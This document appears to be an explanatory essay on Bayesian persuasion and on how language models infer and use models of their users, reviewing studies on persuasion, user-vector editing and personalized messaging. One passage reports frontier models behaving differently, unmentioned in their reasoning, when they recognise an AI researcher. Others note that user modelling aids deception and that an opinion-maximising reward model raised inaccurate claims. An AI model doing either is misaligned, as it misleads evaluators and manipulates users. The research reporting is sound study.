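If the seller can't tell the two types apart, it has to give everyone the same trial. The short trial persuades only the ready buyers, for total sales of 30 per cent. The long trial persuades both types 40 per cent of the time, so the seller chooses the long one.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's graphical method confirms that no other single trial does better. It starts with a graph of the share of shoppers who buy against the probability that the product suits them. The share is zero below 0.5, a half from 0.5 to 0.75, and one from there on. A string stretched tightly over the top of the graph runs straight from zero to the corner at 0.75. Its height above the prior of 0.3 is 0.4, the highest share the seller can achieve.

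A seller whose user model identifies each shopper's type can sell more by offering ready buyers the short trial and cautious buyers the long one. Total sales are then (60 + 40) / 2, or 50 per cent.

### What the shoppers get

Suppose a ready buyer gains $50 from a suitable product and loses $50 on an unsuitable one, while a cautious buyer gains $25 or loses $75. With these amounts, the formula for the action threshold gives the 0.5 and 0.75 above.

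| What the seller offers | Ready buyers who buy | Cautious buyers who buy | Total sales | Average gain, ready | Average gain, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trial | 0% | 0% | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| A trial that reveals everything | 30% | 30% | 30% | $15.00 | $7.50 |
| The long trial for everyone | 40% | 40% | 40% | $10.00 | $0 |
| A trial tailored to each type | 60% | 40% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

Under the tailored policy, shoppers are no better off on average than they would be without a trial. Some are delighted with what they bought, but others lose enough money to offset those gains. Tailoring raises sales by 10 percentage points and removes the $10 that ready buyers gained when the seller couldn't identify them.

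Kamenica and Gentzkow reach a similar result in their example of a firm that lets customers try its product. The firm's best trial separates people who are sure the product is not for them from people who are only just willing to buy, and the firm captures the customers' whole benefit. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that a car salesman might tell some buyers that a car is wrong for them, because this makes his recommendation to the others more credible. Advice against buying is therefore poor evidence that an adviser is working for the customer.

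Rational shoppers can always ignore a trial, so in this model they can't end up worse off on average than they would be with no information, but this protection is weak. An adviser who served the shoppers would offer the trial that reveals everything, which is worth $15 to a ready buyer and $7.50 to a cautious one.

### Why inferring pays better than asking

The seller could ask each shopper their type, but a ready buyer who understood the policy would claim to be cautious, because the long trial is worth $10 to them and the short one nothing. To get honest answers, the seller would have to make the ready buyers' trial more informative. That would lose as many sales as tailoring gained, returning total sales to 40 per cent in this example.

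*Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (2024) proves a general version of this result for people who also differ in how much effort it takes them to pay attention. If a sender tailors information to what people report about themselves, and people have no reason to lie, the sender could get the same outcome with a single policy for everyone.

A user model avoids this limit because it uses behaviour instead of answers. A shopper who knew about the inference might try to act cautious, for example by lingering over reviews, but would first have to know which behaviour the program tracked. The whole gain from 40 to 50 per cent in the worked example depends on the seller learning something the shopper would have preferred to keep private.

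### What the theory takes for granted

In this theory, the sender commits to a disclosure policy before learning the facts. Without that commitment, a seller who learned that the product didn't suit a shopper would still want to report a good result. Shoppers would expect this and ignore every report, so their estimated probability that the product suits them would stay at 0.3, too low for them to buy.

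Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings where commitment is realistic. The law obliges American prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused. Leading medical journals consider only clinical trials that were registered in advance. Customers who try a product for free see the result for themselves. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that letting the sender withhold findings doesn't change the outcome if the receiver knows which test the sender chose and can verify whatever the sender reports. Where none of this holds, their figures are an upper limit on what a sender can gain from a rational receiver.

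*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) examines when a sender can reach that limit without committing. One obstacle is that the sender may have been unable to run any test, so a seller with bad results could stay silent and claim to have none. Silence must lead to no sale to prevent this, but then a few people whom the product suits will not buy because the seller really has no results. The best policy in the shop example requires everyone the product suits to buy, so even a small chance that the seller has no results makes that policy impossible.

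The theory also assumes that receivers know which policy they face. Suppose cautious buyers get the short trial but believe it is the long one. Sixty per cent of them enjoy it and buy, thinking the product has a 0.75 probability of suiting them when the true probability is 0.5. They lose an average of $15 each. Total sales rise to 60 per cent, even though the seller has reported no false result. A policy that left people no worse off therefore costs them money when the seller hides which trial it chose.

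An assistant that tailors its answers in private is closer to this second case than to the theory's ideal. Users see the answer they received, but usually can't see what the assistant would have told someone else, or what it would have told them if the facts had been different.

Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that if persuasion systematically harms the people who receive it, this suggests that they are not fully rational. Their theory therefore describes how a sender can gain without exploiting any error. It doesn't measure how easily real people are swayed, and a sender who could also exploit errors might gain more.

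### When the sender is unsure of the receiver

The seller in the shop example either knew each shopper's type or knew that the two types were equally common. Kosterina (2022), in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, instead studies a sender who doesn't know the receiver's prior and prepares for the worst case. A sender who knows the prior recommends action in every case above some cut-off and in none below it. Kosterina's sender recommends action in a wider range of cases, but with a lower probability in each.

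Kosterina proves that not knowing the receiver's prior always hurts the sender, and that the receiver strictly prefers an ignorant sender to one who knows the prior exactly. This supports keeping user models away from anyone whose aims differ from the user's. But making an already ignorant sender more ignorant can hurt both sides, because a hedging prosecutor, for instance, may get completely innocent people convicted.

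Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) prove in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* that a sender who knows the receiver's preferences almost exactly will, in nearly all cases, do almost as well as one who knows them perfectly. The exceptions are cases where the sender's plan depends on how the receiver breaks a tie. In one example, the sender is a job candidate, and the recruiter is almost indifferent between giving a qualified person a short contract and a long one. If the recruiter breaks the tie in the candidate's favour, the candidate can expect a payoff of 0.5. If the recruiter slightly prefers the short contract, the payoff is below 0.1, whatever references the candidate arranges.

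A sender can also reduce the uncertainty before choosing a message. In *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation*, Harris, Immorlica and colleagues (2023) let the sender query a simulation of the receiver a limited number of times. They give an efficient method for choosing the queries and show that more precise beliefs about the receiver increase the sender's expected gains. In the shop example, the seller would only need to ask the simulation whether this shopper would buy at a probability of 0.6. The answer would show whether the shopper is a ready or a cautious buyer, which raises expected sales from 40 to 50 per cent without the shopper answering anything.

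The simulation could represent experiments on a small share of a marketplace's users, or a machine-learning model that predicts behaviour. Harris and colleagues also consider simulations that are sometimes wrong. A language model that can play a customer is an obvious candidate for such a simulation, though this ability doesn't establish how accurately it predicts real customers.

Past behaviour can also help a sender infer the receiver's prior beliefs. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) studies a sender who has seen the choices of earlier people with the same preferences as the receiver. The sender treats every prior that could explain those choices as possible, and picks the policy that does best in the worst case. *Information Design with Unknown Prior (Extended Abstract)* (Lin and Li, 2025) considers a sender who starts without knowing the prior and learns through repeated interactions.

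Receivers can protect themselves by getting information elsewhere. A ready buyer who has just enjoyed the short trial is exactly undecided, so even a little independent evidence is valuable. Suppose a friend correctly judges whether the product will suit the buyer 80 per cent of the time, and the buyer goes ahead only if the friend approves. Of 1,000 ready buyers, the number who buy falls from 600 to 300, of whom the product suits 240. The average gain per ready buyer rises from zero to $9.

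The seller would have reason to change the trial in response. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026), the receiver has an outside source of information that the sender can neither see nor control. The sender at first knows nothing about how reliable that source is, but learns this from the receiver's actions over repeated rounds and then commits to a policy that accounts for it.

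## User models inside language models

Lumière and PRACMA used networks whose designers fixed in advance what the programs would estimate about a person. A language model is trained to predict text without a hand-designed network of this kind. Because what people write depends on who they are and what they want, a model can predict the next words better if it infers something about the writer.

Some of these inferences form an implicit user model, which is information about the user that a language model infers and holds in its activations without being asked to. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues examined several chatbots whose internals are open to researchers and found consistent patterns in the activations that corresponded to the chatbots' inferences about key aspects of the user.

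*Language Models Model Us*, an essay on how quickly models can infer facts about the author of a text, raised the dual-use concern early. It argued that this ability would help a misaligned model deceive people. A deceiver who says something unbelievable loses the listener's trust, so a lasting deception requires a good model of what the listener already believes.

More recent models also adapt to who they infer the user is. *User Awareness in Frontier Models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) found that several leading models, including Claude Sonnet 5, can behave differently when they recognise the user as a particular AI researcher. For example, they may report less confidence about their own behaviour or reason more often before answering. The effects varied between models and individuals, and the models rarely mentioned them in their written reasoning. A researcher who tests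 a model under their own name may therefore see behaviour that an ordinary user would not.

### Belief Self-Distillation

To study an implicit user model, researchers have to separate it from everything else in the activations. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, do this with two copies of the same language model, called the teacher and the student. Both are frozen, meaning that training doesn't change them. The method has four steps:

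1. The model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user. The researchers record the probability it gives to each answer, averaged over several wordings and orders of the options. They call these probabilities the model's beliefs.
2. The teacher reads the conversation with no question attached. The researchers take its activations at one layer, after the last word, and multiply them by a matrix A. This compresses 4,096 numbers into a user vector of 128.
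3. The student receives a question about the user but not the conversation. A second matrix, B, expands the user vector to full size and adds it to the student's activations.
4. Training adjusts A and B until the student's answers match the beliefs recorded in the first step.

In symbols, h is a copy's activations and v is the user vector:

v = A h(teacher)

new h(student) = h(student) + B v

Suppose, for illustration, that after a conversation about cheap hostels the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the user having a low, middle or high income. The student hasn't seen the conversation, so it might start at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The 128 numbers are its only source of information about this user, so they must encode what the teacher inferred about income to move the student to the teacher's probabilities.

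Holmov and colleagues trained the matrices on about 50,000 conversations and prompts. They asked about 13 attributes, including gender, income, political orientation, emotional state and trust in AI. One question was whether the user wanted the truth, confirmation or help persuading someone. Another was whether the user preferred anecdotes, intuition, data or theory as evidence, which is close to what a persuasion profile records.

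The researchers trained simple classifiers to recover the model's beliefs about the user from the user vector. They scored the classifiers on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. In all three models tested, the score was within 0.04 of what classifiers achieved with the full activations. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the score was 0.67 with the user vector and 0.70 with the full activations. These scores measure how well the vector captures the model's beliefs about the user, and those beliefs may be wrong.

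Editing the user vector tests whether the model uses this information. To change an inferred income from middle to low, the researchers averaged the user vectors for conversations in each group, subtracted the middle-income average from the low-income one, and added the difference to the model's activations through B. In Llama-3.1-8B, such edits changed 78 per cent of the model's answers about the user to the intended value. Ordinary steering, which calculates the difference from the full activations, changed 21 per cent, and a random edit of the same size changed 13 per cent. The advantage over ordinary steering was smaller in the other two models, at 23 and 13 percentage points.

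When the researchers changed one attribute in Llama, the model's answers about each of the other attributes also flipped, on average, 37 per cent of the time. An operator who edited an assistant to treat every user as wealthy might therefore also change what it infers about their politics or education.

Changing the vector can alter ordinary replies as well as answers to questions about the user. Lowering the inferred income led the model to recommend cheaper travel. Holmov and colleagues also found that what a model infers about a user's intentions affects whether it refuses a request. The travel example and a few others like it are only illustrations, so the evidence that edits change multiple-choice answers is much stronger than the evidence that they change everyday advice.

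Most of each user vector was the same for all users. The three models represented the average user as a middle-income European man with no political leaning, though most of these assumptions were weak. The differences between users followed similar patterns in all three models. After the researchers rotated one model's user vectors to line up with another's, the second model's belief changed to match the first's in 53 to 54 per cent of the cases where the two had disagreed, compared with 30 per cent for a random rotation. Someone who had learned to edit one model's user vectors would therefore find it easier to edit another's.

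Tests that state facts about the user can miss what a model infers from ordinary conversation. Holmov and colleagues trained classifiers on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user. The classifiers scored at least 0.98 on similar prompts but about 0.4 on natural conversations, where the model had to infer the same attributes from how people wrote.

The method finds only the attributes that researchers think to look for, and Holmov and colleagues applied it to one layer of three fairly small models. It also requires access to a model's activations, which a company running its own model has but its users normally don't.

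### User models written in sentences

Other recent systems write their user models in plain language. One is Shaikh and colleagues' General User Model (GUM), which inferred from a wedding invitation that a researcher needed a suit. In GUM, one language model describes what is on the screen and what the person is doing. Another turns the descriptions into statements, each with a confidence score, the observations behind it, and a rating of how quickly it will go out of date. For example, a statement that someone is a doctoral student stays true for years, but one that they are fixing a bug may be outdated within hours. As new observations arrive, the program looks up related statements and revises them.

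Shaikh and colleagues asked 18 people to judge statements that GUM had generated from their recent email. On average, participants rated the statements about 76 per cent accurate, and they rated the statements with the highest confidence score 100 per cent accurate. A later trial, in which five people let the system monitor their screens for five days, gave similar results. This is better evidence than Lumière's designers offered, but both samples were small.

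An assistant built on GUM uses Horvitz's 1999 expected-utility rule to decide whether to interrupt the user. Because the rule considers each suggestion separately, too many still got through, so the researchers limited the assistant to one suggestion a minute.

The big change from 1999 is that this assistant uses a language model to estimate the benefit and the costs as well as the probability, whereas LookOut's designers or users set its utilities. This helps because nobody could assign utilities in advance to every suggestion such an assistant might make. It also makes the utilities easier to replace, since an operator could change whose benefit counts by rewording the prompt, without the change appearing in any table of numbers.

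GUM mostly records what people do, while the system in *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to infer why. It also starts from screenshots. It groups a day's observations into insights about the person's motives, then groups those insights across several days. The same observation can support more than one insight. Taking on administrative tasks may suggest that someone overcommits if they also volunteer for extra work, or that they are procrastinating if they have left more important work unfinished.

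For example, GUM recorded that one participant used a particular timer website in his work sessions, while Behavior Latticing inferred that he turned to productivity tools after tasks had piled up and that the tools didn't always get him working.

Nine people rated statements from both systems about themselves, on a scale from −3 to +3, giving 174 ratings in all.

| | Behavior Latticing | GUM |
|---|---|---|
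| "Reveals something important about who I am" | +1.17 | −0.37 |
| "This statement about me is accurate" | +1.30 | +1.72 |

The difference in depth was statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not (p = 0.08). With so few participants, a nonsignificant difference doesn't show that the insights were as accurate as the plainer statements. People also tend to accept vague descriptions of their personality as true, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. Zhao and colleagues could have tested for it by showing participants insights drawn from a stranger's screen, but their comparison used only statements about the participants themselves.

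Some of the errors were judgements about how a person ought to live. In one insight, the system treated the time a participant spent cooking with friends as a problem because it competed with his research. He agreed that the two competed, but not that this was bad. Another participant thought several insights were skewed because the system had observed her only during spring break.

In a second study with 12 people, Zhao and colleagues used the insights to propose actions for an assistant. Participants rated these proposals higher for addressing their underlying needs than proposals based only on the task (4.60 against 3.84 on a scale from 1 to 7). The two sets were equally useful for the immediate task. Knowing someone's motives therefore seems to help an assistant serve that person. But it could also help others steer them. One insight, drawn from a participant's habits of checking Instagram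 likes, coding rankings and his peers' salaries, was that he often judged himself by outside measures. An assistant could use this to help him set his own goals, but a seller could also use it to pitch him products his peers had just bought.

*Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for inferring shoppers' motives from their behavior. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. For each click in a set of Amazon shopping sessions, a language model reconstructs which alternatives were on the page, because the choice of one air freshener means little unless we know what else was available. The model then suggests several beliefs that could explain the choice, and combines these beliefs into a profile of the shopper's interests, values and way of making decisions.

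The shoppers had also given interviews and taken personality tests. The portraits inferred from clicks did at least as well as portraits based on the interviews in tasks such as predicting the shoppers' attitudes to shopping. The researchers, who work at the bank JPMorganChase, also used such portraits to arrange the content of a prototype banking app. Someone's shopping habits could therefore influence how a bank presents its products to them.

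All three systems produce statements that a person could read and dispute. GUM gives each statement its own confidence score, so it may give a statement a score of 0.5 without listing any alternatives. Gena's proposal for "mind modeling" instead keeps several competing explanations, like the care robot's three explanations for a patient's hesitation, and updates their probabilities after each exchange. It also separates the estimate of the user's mind from the rule that chooses an action. Gena has not yet tested the design, so the accuracy of its explanations is unknown.

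### Inferring beliefs in order to persuade

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, apply the same kind of inference to persuasion. Before each reply, their agent makes three estimates:

- Desire: whether the person is unwilling, hesitant or willing to do what the agent is recommending.
- Belief: what the person sees as the good and bad points of the recommendation.
- Strategy: which of nine techniques to use next, such as reflecting the person's feelings, telling a personal story or making a logical argument.

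The agent bases these estimates partly on similar moments in 404 earlier conversations, which human annotators had labelled. To estimate desire, it averages a language model's probability for each label with that label's share of the five most similar examples. Suppose the model gives 0.3 to "unwilling" and 0.6 to "hesitant", while four of the five examples are labelled "unwilling" and one "hesitant". The averages are 0.55 and 0.4, so the agent treats the person as unwilling.

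Under the annotators' rules, an objection stayed on the list until the conversation had dealt with it. For example, a person who says that a class sounds interesting but expensive counts as hesitant until someone addresses the price. An adviser could use such a list to find out what worries a person, but this agent uses it to choose the next technique. The agent is counted as successful when the person's desire moves towards the target, whether or not the target is good for the person.

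Ma and colleagues tested the estimates on 100 labelled conversations. Their method ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| | Desire correct | Belief score | Strategy correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.6% | 21.8% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-8B alone | 50.4% | 38.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-8B with the method | 72.8% | 54.6% | 39.8% |

The method clearly helped the small model match the annotators, but the strategy scores are less impressive than they look. A strategy counts as correct if the persuader in the record used it, whether or not it worked. The most common strategy, expressing a view, makes up about 30 per cent of the whole dataset, so a program that always chose it would probably have scored higher than GPT-5.

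Six volunteers then talked with the agent and with GPT-5 about topics of their own. Judges found the agent more persuasive in 43 per cent of comparisons and GPT-5 in 26 per cent, with the rest tied. The judges rated the replies, so the test doesn't show how far the volunteers changed their minds. Larger experiments have since measured this for other systems. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that people could use their method for deceptive marketing or manipulation. They recommend that such agents disclose that they are AI and that developers add safeguards in areas such as finance and politics.

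### In what sense this is Bayesian

None of these systems calculates a posterior as Lumière did. Shaikh and colleagues say only that a language model's use of the text in its context can be "loosely interpreted" as Bayesian updating. Chen, Lu and colleagues define their goal as finding the most probable beliefs given the shopper's clicks, but their program has no explicit likelihood and computes no posterior. Ma and colleagues' agent averages two sets of probabilities, which is different from applying Bayes' rule.

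There is a theoretical case for a closer connection. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, describes a language model as predicting each word from a hidden concept z, such as the topic of a text or the kind of person writing it:

p(next word | text) = ∫ p(next word | z) p(z | text) dz

The second factor is a posterior over the unobserved causes of the text. A model that predicts words well enough has to behave as if it had calculated that posterior, even though nobody programmed it to.

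This claim can be tested because Bayes' rule limits how beliefs may change. For example, the order of independent pieces of evidence shouldn't affect the final belief. In the spreadsheet example, a pause followed by a menu search raised the probability that the user needed help from 0.2 to 0.43 and then 0.79. If the search comes first, the probability rises to 0.56 and then to the same 0.79.

A Bayesian also can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction. After the pause, there is a 0.27 probability that the user will search the menus, which would raise the estimate to 0.79, and a 0.73 probability that they won't, which would lower it to 0.29. The weighted average is 0.43, the current estimate. This limit, called the martingale property, also applied to the seller choosing a free trial. According to *Everything Is Prediction*, real language models only partly pass tests of this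 property. For example, their predictions can change when someone reorders the examples in a prompt.

### Learning a user's preferences from choices

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether language models update their beliefs about a user. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and then learned which one the user preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user's preferences stayed the same, and the model had to infer them from the choices. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights.

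For comparison, a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly to all 624 possible sets of preferences chose the right flight 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five. Most language models barely improved. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45 to 51 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 40 to 42. Llama 3 70B did best, rising from 45 to 58. People who took the assistant's role went from 39 to 47. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help much, nor did extending the task to 30 rounds. These models are well behind today's, so the results may not apply to current assistants.

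The researchers then trained three smaller models in two ways. One version learned from conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. The other learned from conversations with the Bayesian program, including its mistakes.

| Accuracy after one round → after five | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 37% → 37% | 36% → 38% | 37% → 37% |
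| Trained on correct answers | 50% → 61% | 48% → 62% | 43% → 53% |
| Trained on the Bayesian program's answers | 57% → 76% | 57% → 75% | 55% → 68% |

Training a model on the Bayesian program's answers works better than training it on correct answers, even though the program is often wrong, because its answers show more clearly what follows from the evidence. Suppose 1,000 users first choose a slow, cheap flight, 700 for the price and 300 because they like long flights. If they are then offered a fast, cheap flight and a slow, expensive one, the 700 want the first and the 300 want the second. Training on correct answers gives the model both answers to what looks like the same question, while the Bayesian program recommends the fast, cheap flight every time. With unlimited examples, a model trained on correct answers should also learn that most such users want the cheap flight, but this training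 set had only ten conversations for each set of preferences.

The skill carried over to tasks Gemma had not been trained on. On hotel recommendations, Gemma's final accuracy was 37 per cent without extra training, 53 per cent after training on correct answers and 66 per cent after Bayesian training. In a shopping task with real products, the figures were 54, 61 and 73 per cent. A shop could therefore train an assistant on invented flights and use it to learn what its own customers want.

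Qiu and colleagues also tested the models with 500 real people. The untrained models did well from the start, probably because most people want cheap flights, but they didn't improve as they got more information about each person. The Bayesian-trained models did improve, and outperformed the exact Bayesian program. People's choices didn't always match their stated preferences, and the trained models handled this inconsistency better.

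### Whether the trained models hold Bayesian beliefs

A model could copy a Bayesian program's answers without estimating anything about the user. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by examining the internals of Qiu and colleagues' models, mainly Gemma. The Bayesian-trained version agreed with the exact program's recommendation 84 per cent of the time, and the version trained on correct answers agreed 69 per cent of the time. The order of the first four rounds made no significant difference for either version, so both passed the order test on this small task.

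The Bayesian-trained model's mistakes were also more reasonable. When it was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52 per cent to the exact program's second-ranked option and 17 per cent to the worst option. It tended to be uncertain when the exact program was uncertain (a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the other version).

Tsvilodub and colleagues could read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both models. To test whether the models used these estimates, they inserted activations that represented a different preference, such as a strong liking for low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same otherwise. The Bayesian-trained model scored 0.77 on this test, while the other scored 0.52, close to chance.

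The Bayesian-trained model seems to rely more on gathering evidence from all the rounds at once than on updating a running estimate after each round, which is how the calculations for the spreadsheet user worked. When the researchers restricted the flow of information so that the model had to carry a running estimate from each round to the next, its agreement with the exact program fell from 84 to 56 per cent. When they blocked the running estimate but let the model gather evidence from all the rounds at once, agreement fell only to 68 per cent. Both restrictions reduced agreement, so the model probably uses some mixture of the two methods.

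Finally, the researchers used expected utility to calculate the best recommendation from the preferences they had read from each model's activations. For the Bayesian-trained model, this raised agreement with the exact program only from 84 to 86 per cent, so it was already using nearly everything it had inferred. For the model trained on correct answers, agreement rose from 69 to 78 per cent, so judging that model by its recommendations alone would have underestimated how much it had inferred about the user.

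## How much knowing the user adds to persuasion by AI

A language model can infer a good deal about the person it is talking to, but doing so makes it more persuasive only if different people respond to different arguments. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest test so far, three experiments with 19 language models and 707 political issues. About 42,000 British adults gave 76,977 responses, with some people taking part more than once.

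Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100. They then talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in percentage points.

### What personal data added

In some randomly chosen conversations, the model also received information about the participant. The simplest version added the participant's first rating and their written explanation of it to the model's prompt. Other versions added nine more facts, including age, education, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.

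The models moved people 8.5 points without information about them, and having that information added 0.43 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), an increase of about 5 per cent. No method of supplying the information added more than 1 point.

The gain from knowing the user depends on how differently people respond to the available arguments and how accurately the model classifies them. Suppose there are two arguments for a policy. Half the population moves 9 points on hearing the first and 8 on hearing the second, and the other half does the reverse. A model that can't distinguish the groups moves people 8.5 points on average, whichever argument it uses. A model that classifies everyone correctly can use the better argument for each person and move them 9 points, a gain of 0.5. If it classifies only 70 per cent of people correctly, it moves them 8.7 points on average, a gain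 of 0.2.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people differ little in which messages persuade them. Their result would also fit if people differed more but facts such as age and party predicted those differences poorly. At 70 per cent accuracy, a gap of about 2 points between the two arguments would produce the observed 0.43. A persuasion profile built from someone's earlier responses might predict them better, but the experiments did not include one.

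The comparison also leaves out most of what the model could learn from the conversation itself. Even without a file on the participant, the model had access to everything the person wrote over an average of seven turns. The figure of 0.43 therefore measures only what the file added to the conversation, and the whole user model could add more. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than a 200-word message by the same model. Some of that advantage may come from answering what the person said, but a conversation also has room for more arguments.

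Knowing more about a person did not reliably make AI more persuasive. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a simulation study, proposes that a broad profile will change opinions more than knowledge of a person's previous answer alone. In one of Hackenburg's experiments, knowing only the person's first rating and explanation added 0.62 points. In another, models fine-tuned on conversations that included all nine extra facts gained only 0.02 points from personal data. The experiments used different models, so they don't refute the proposal, but they don't support it either.

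### What predicting reactions added

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model, a model that scores candidate replies, on 56,283 earlier conversations. It learned to predict, from a conversation up to any given point, how far the person's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The reward model served as a reaction model. PRACMA, the car-selling program of the 1990s, chose its remarks in a similar way, but its designers had written its simulated buyer by hand.

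The table compares this method with other changes to the persuader. "Open" models are those the researchers could retrain themselves, and "closed" models are those that companies run on their own computers.

| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personal data about the user | +0.43 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | +2.32 |
| Reward model choosing replies, closed models | +0.63 |
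| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.59 |

For open models, predicting how people would react to the next reply added about five times as much as knowing who they were. With the reward model, Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, went from 5.9 points to 9.0, compared with 8.5 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o in the same study. An operator can therefore get this benefit without one of the most capable models, but it does need records of how people's opinions changed.

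For closed models, the advantage over personal data was too small to be reliable. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models wrote replies that were too much alike. If the replies' effects follow a bell curve, the average gain from choosing the best-scoring one is:

gain per turn = r × s × m

Here s is the standard deviation of the replies' true effects, r is the correlation between the predicted and true effects, and m depends on the number of candidates: m is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20. Writing 20 replies instead of 12 therefore raises the gain by only 15 per cent, whereas halving s halves the gain.

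The reward model may not have learned much about individuals. Its input included the person's messages, so it could have learned which reply suits someone who has just raised a particular objection, but it could also have learned which replies work on nearly everyone. Telling these apart would have required hiding the person's messages from the reward model in some conversations, which the researchers did not do.

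Information works on nearly everyone. Across the prompts, each additional factual claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The reward model raised the number of claims in open models' conversations by 1.15, which at that rate would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. This rough calculation suggests that the reward model did more than add facts, perhaps by picking better ones or making them fit the conversation.

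The reward model also reduced the share of accurate claims in the open models' conversations by 2.2 percentage points. It had been trained to predict changes of opinion, with no penalty for false claims. Unlike the Nice Argument Generator, this system did not test its arguments against the evidence.

If personal data helped mainly by improving predictions, it should have added more to persuasion when a reward model chose the replies. The results were inconsistent.

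| Effect of personal data | Without the reward model | With the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Second study, open models | +0.25 | +0.89 |
| Second study, closed models | −0.20 | +0.78 |
| Third study, closed models | +0.77 | +0.35 |

Each difference between the two columns could easily be due to chance, so it remains unclear whether the two kinds of knowledge strengthen each other.

Finally, the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, training and use of personal data moved people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they had initially disagreed. About 30 per cent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. The participants were paid and had agreed to discuss politics, and people may be less willing to sit through such conversations in ordinary life. The newest models in the experiments date from early 2025, so current models may be more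 persuasive.

### Why other experiments seem to disagree

A debate experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), is often cited as evidence that personalization has a large effect. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the experiment as finding that GPT-4, when given demographic information about its opponent, was more persuasive than a human debater in roughly two-thirds of trials. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes the result as an 81.2 per cent increase in the odds of persuasion compared with a persuader who lacked personal data.

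The two figures appear to describe the same result. If the odds start out even, an 81.2 per cent increase makes them 1.81 to 1, which is a probability of 64 per cent, or about two-thirds. The comparison was therefore between GPT-4 with personal data and people without them. Because both the debater and the information differed, it can't show how much of the advantage came from the information. Measuring that requires comparing GPT-4 with and without personal data, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their models.

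Other research comparing AI with human persuaders adds little evidence about the effect of knowing the user. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 such comparisons from seven studies and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. Only one of the 12 gave the model personal data, and it came from the debate experiment.

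Study size matters too, and the debate comparison had only 300 participants. In one of Hackenburg's comparisons, about 2,000 conversations gave a standard error of 0.69 points, so 300 would give about 1.8. An estimated effect would then have to reach about 3.5 points to be statistically significant, eight times the 0.43 points that the large experiments found. A study of that size will usually miss a small effect, and when it does detect one, it will overestimate the effect's size.

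### Donations and advertisements

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) directly compared personalized and generic messages in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* and measured actual donations. In each of two experiments, about 650 Americans read six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, and could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. People wrote half the posts, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote the other half.

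Some posts were generic, and some matched the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity. Others were falsely personalized, or written for someone with the opposite traits. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

| Share of the bonus donated per post, second experiment | |
|---|---|
| Personalized | 13.7% |
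| Generic | 11.1% |
| Falsely personalized | 11.0% |

In the first experiment, personalized posts did not raise significantly larger donations than generic ones, and falsely personalized posts raised less. In the second, personalization increased donations, but only by about a quarter of a cent per post. The AI's posts were the same in both experiments, but the human writers changed from students with training in behavioural science to members of the public writing for people like themselves. That change may explain the different results, but so may chance, because the participants were also new and the effects were small.

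The gain is also weak evidence about language models in particular, because it comes from human and AI posts combined. In the second experiment, readers of the AI's posts rated the personalized and generic ones almost equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7. Because every participant saw all six posts together, the experiments can't show whether personalization increased total giving or just moved money from one charity to another.

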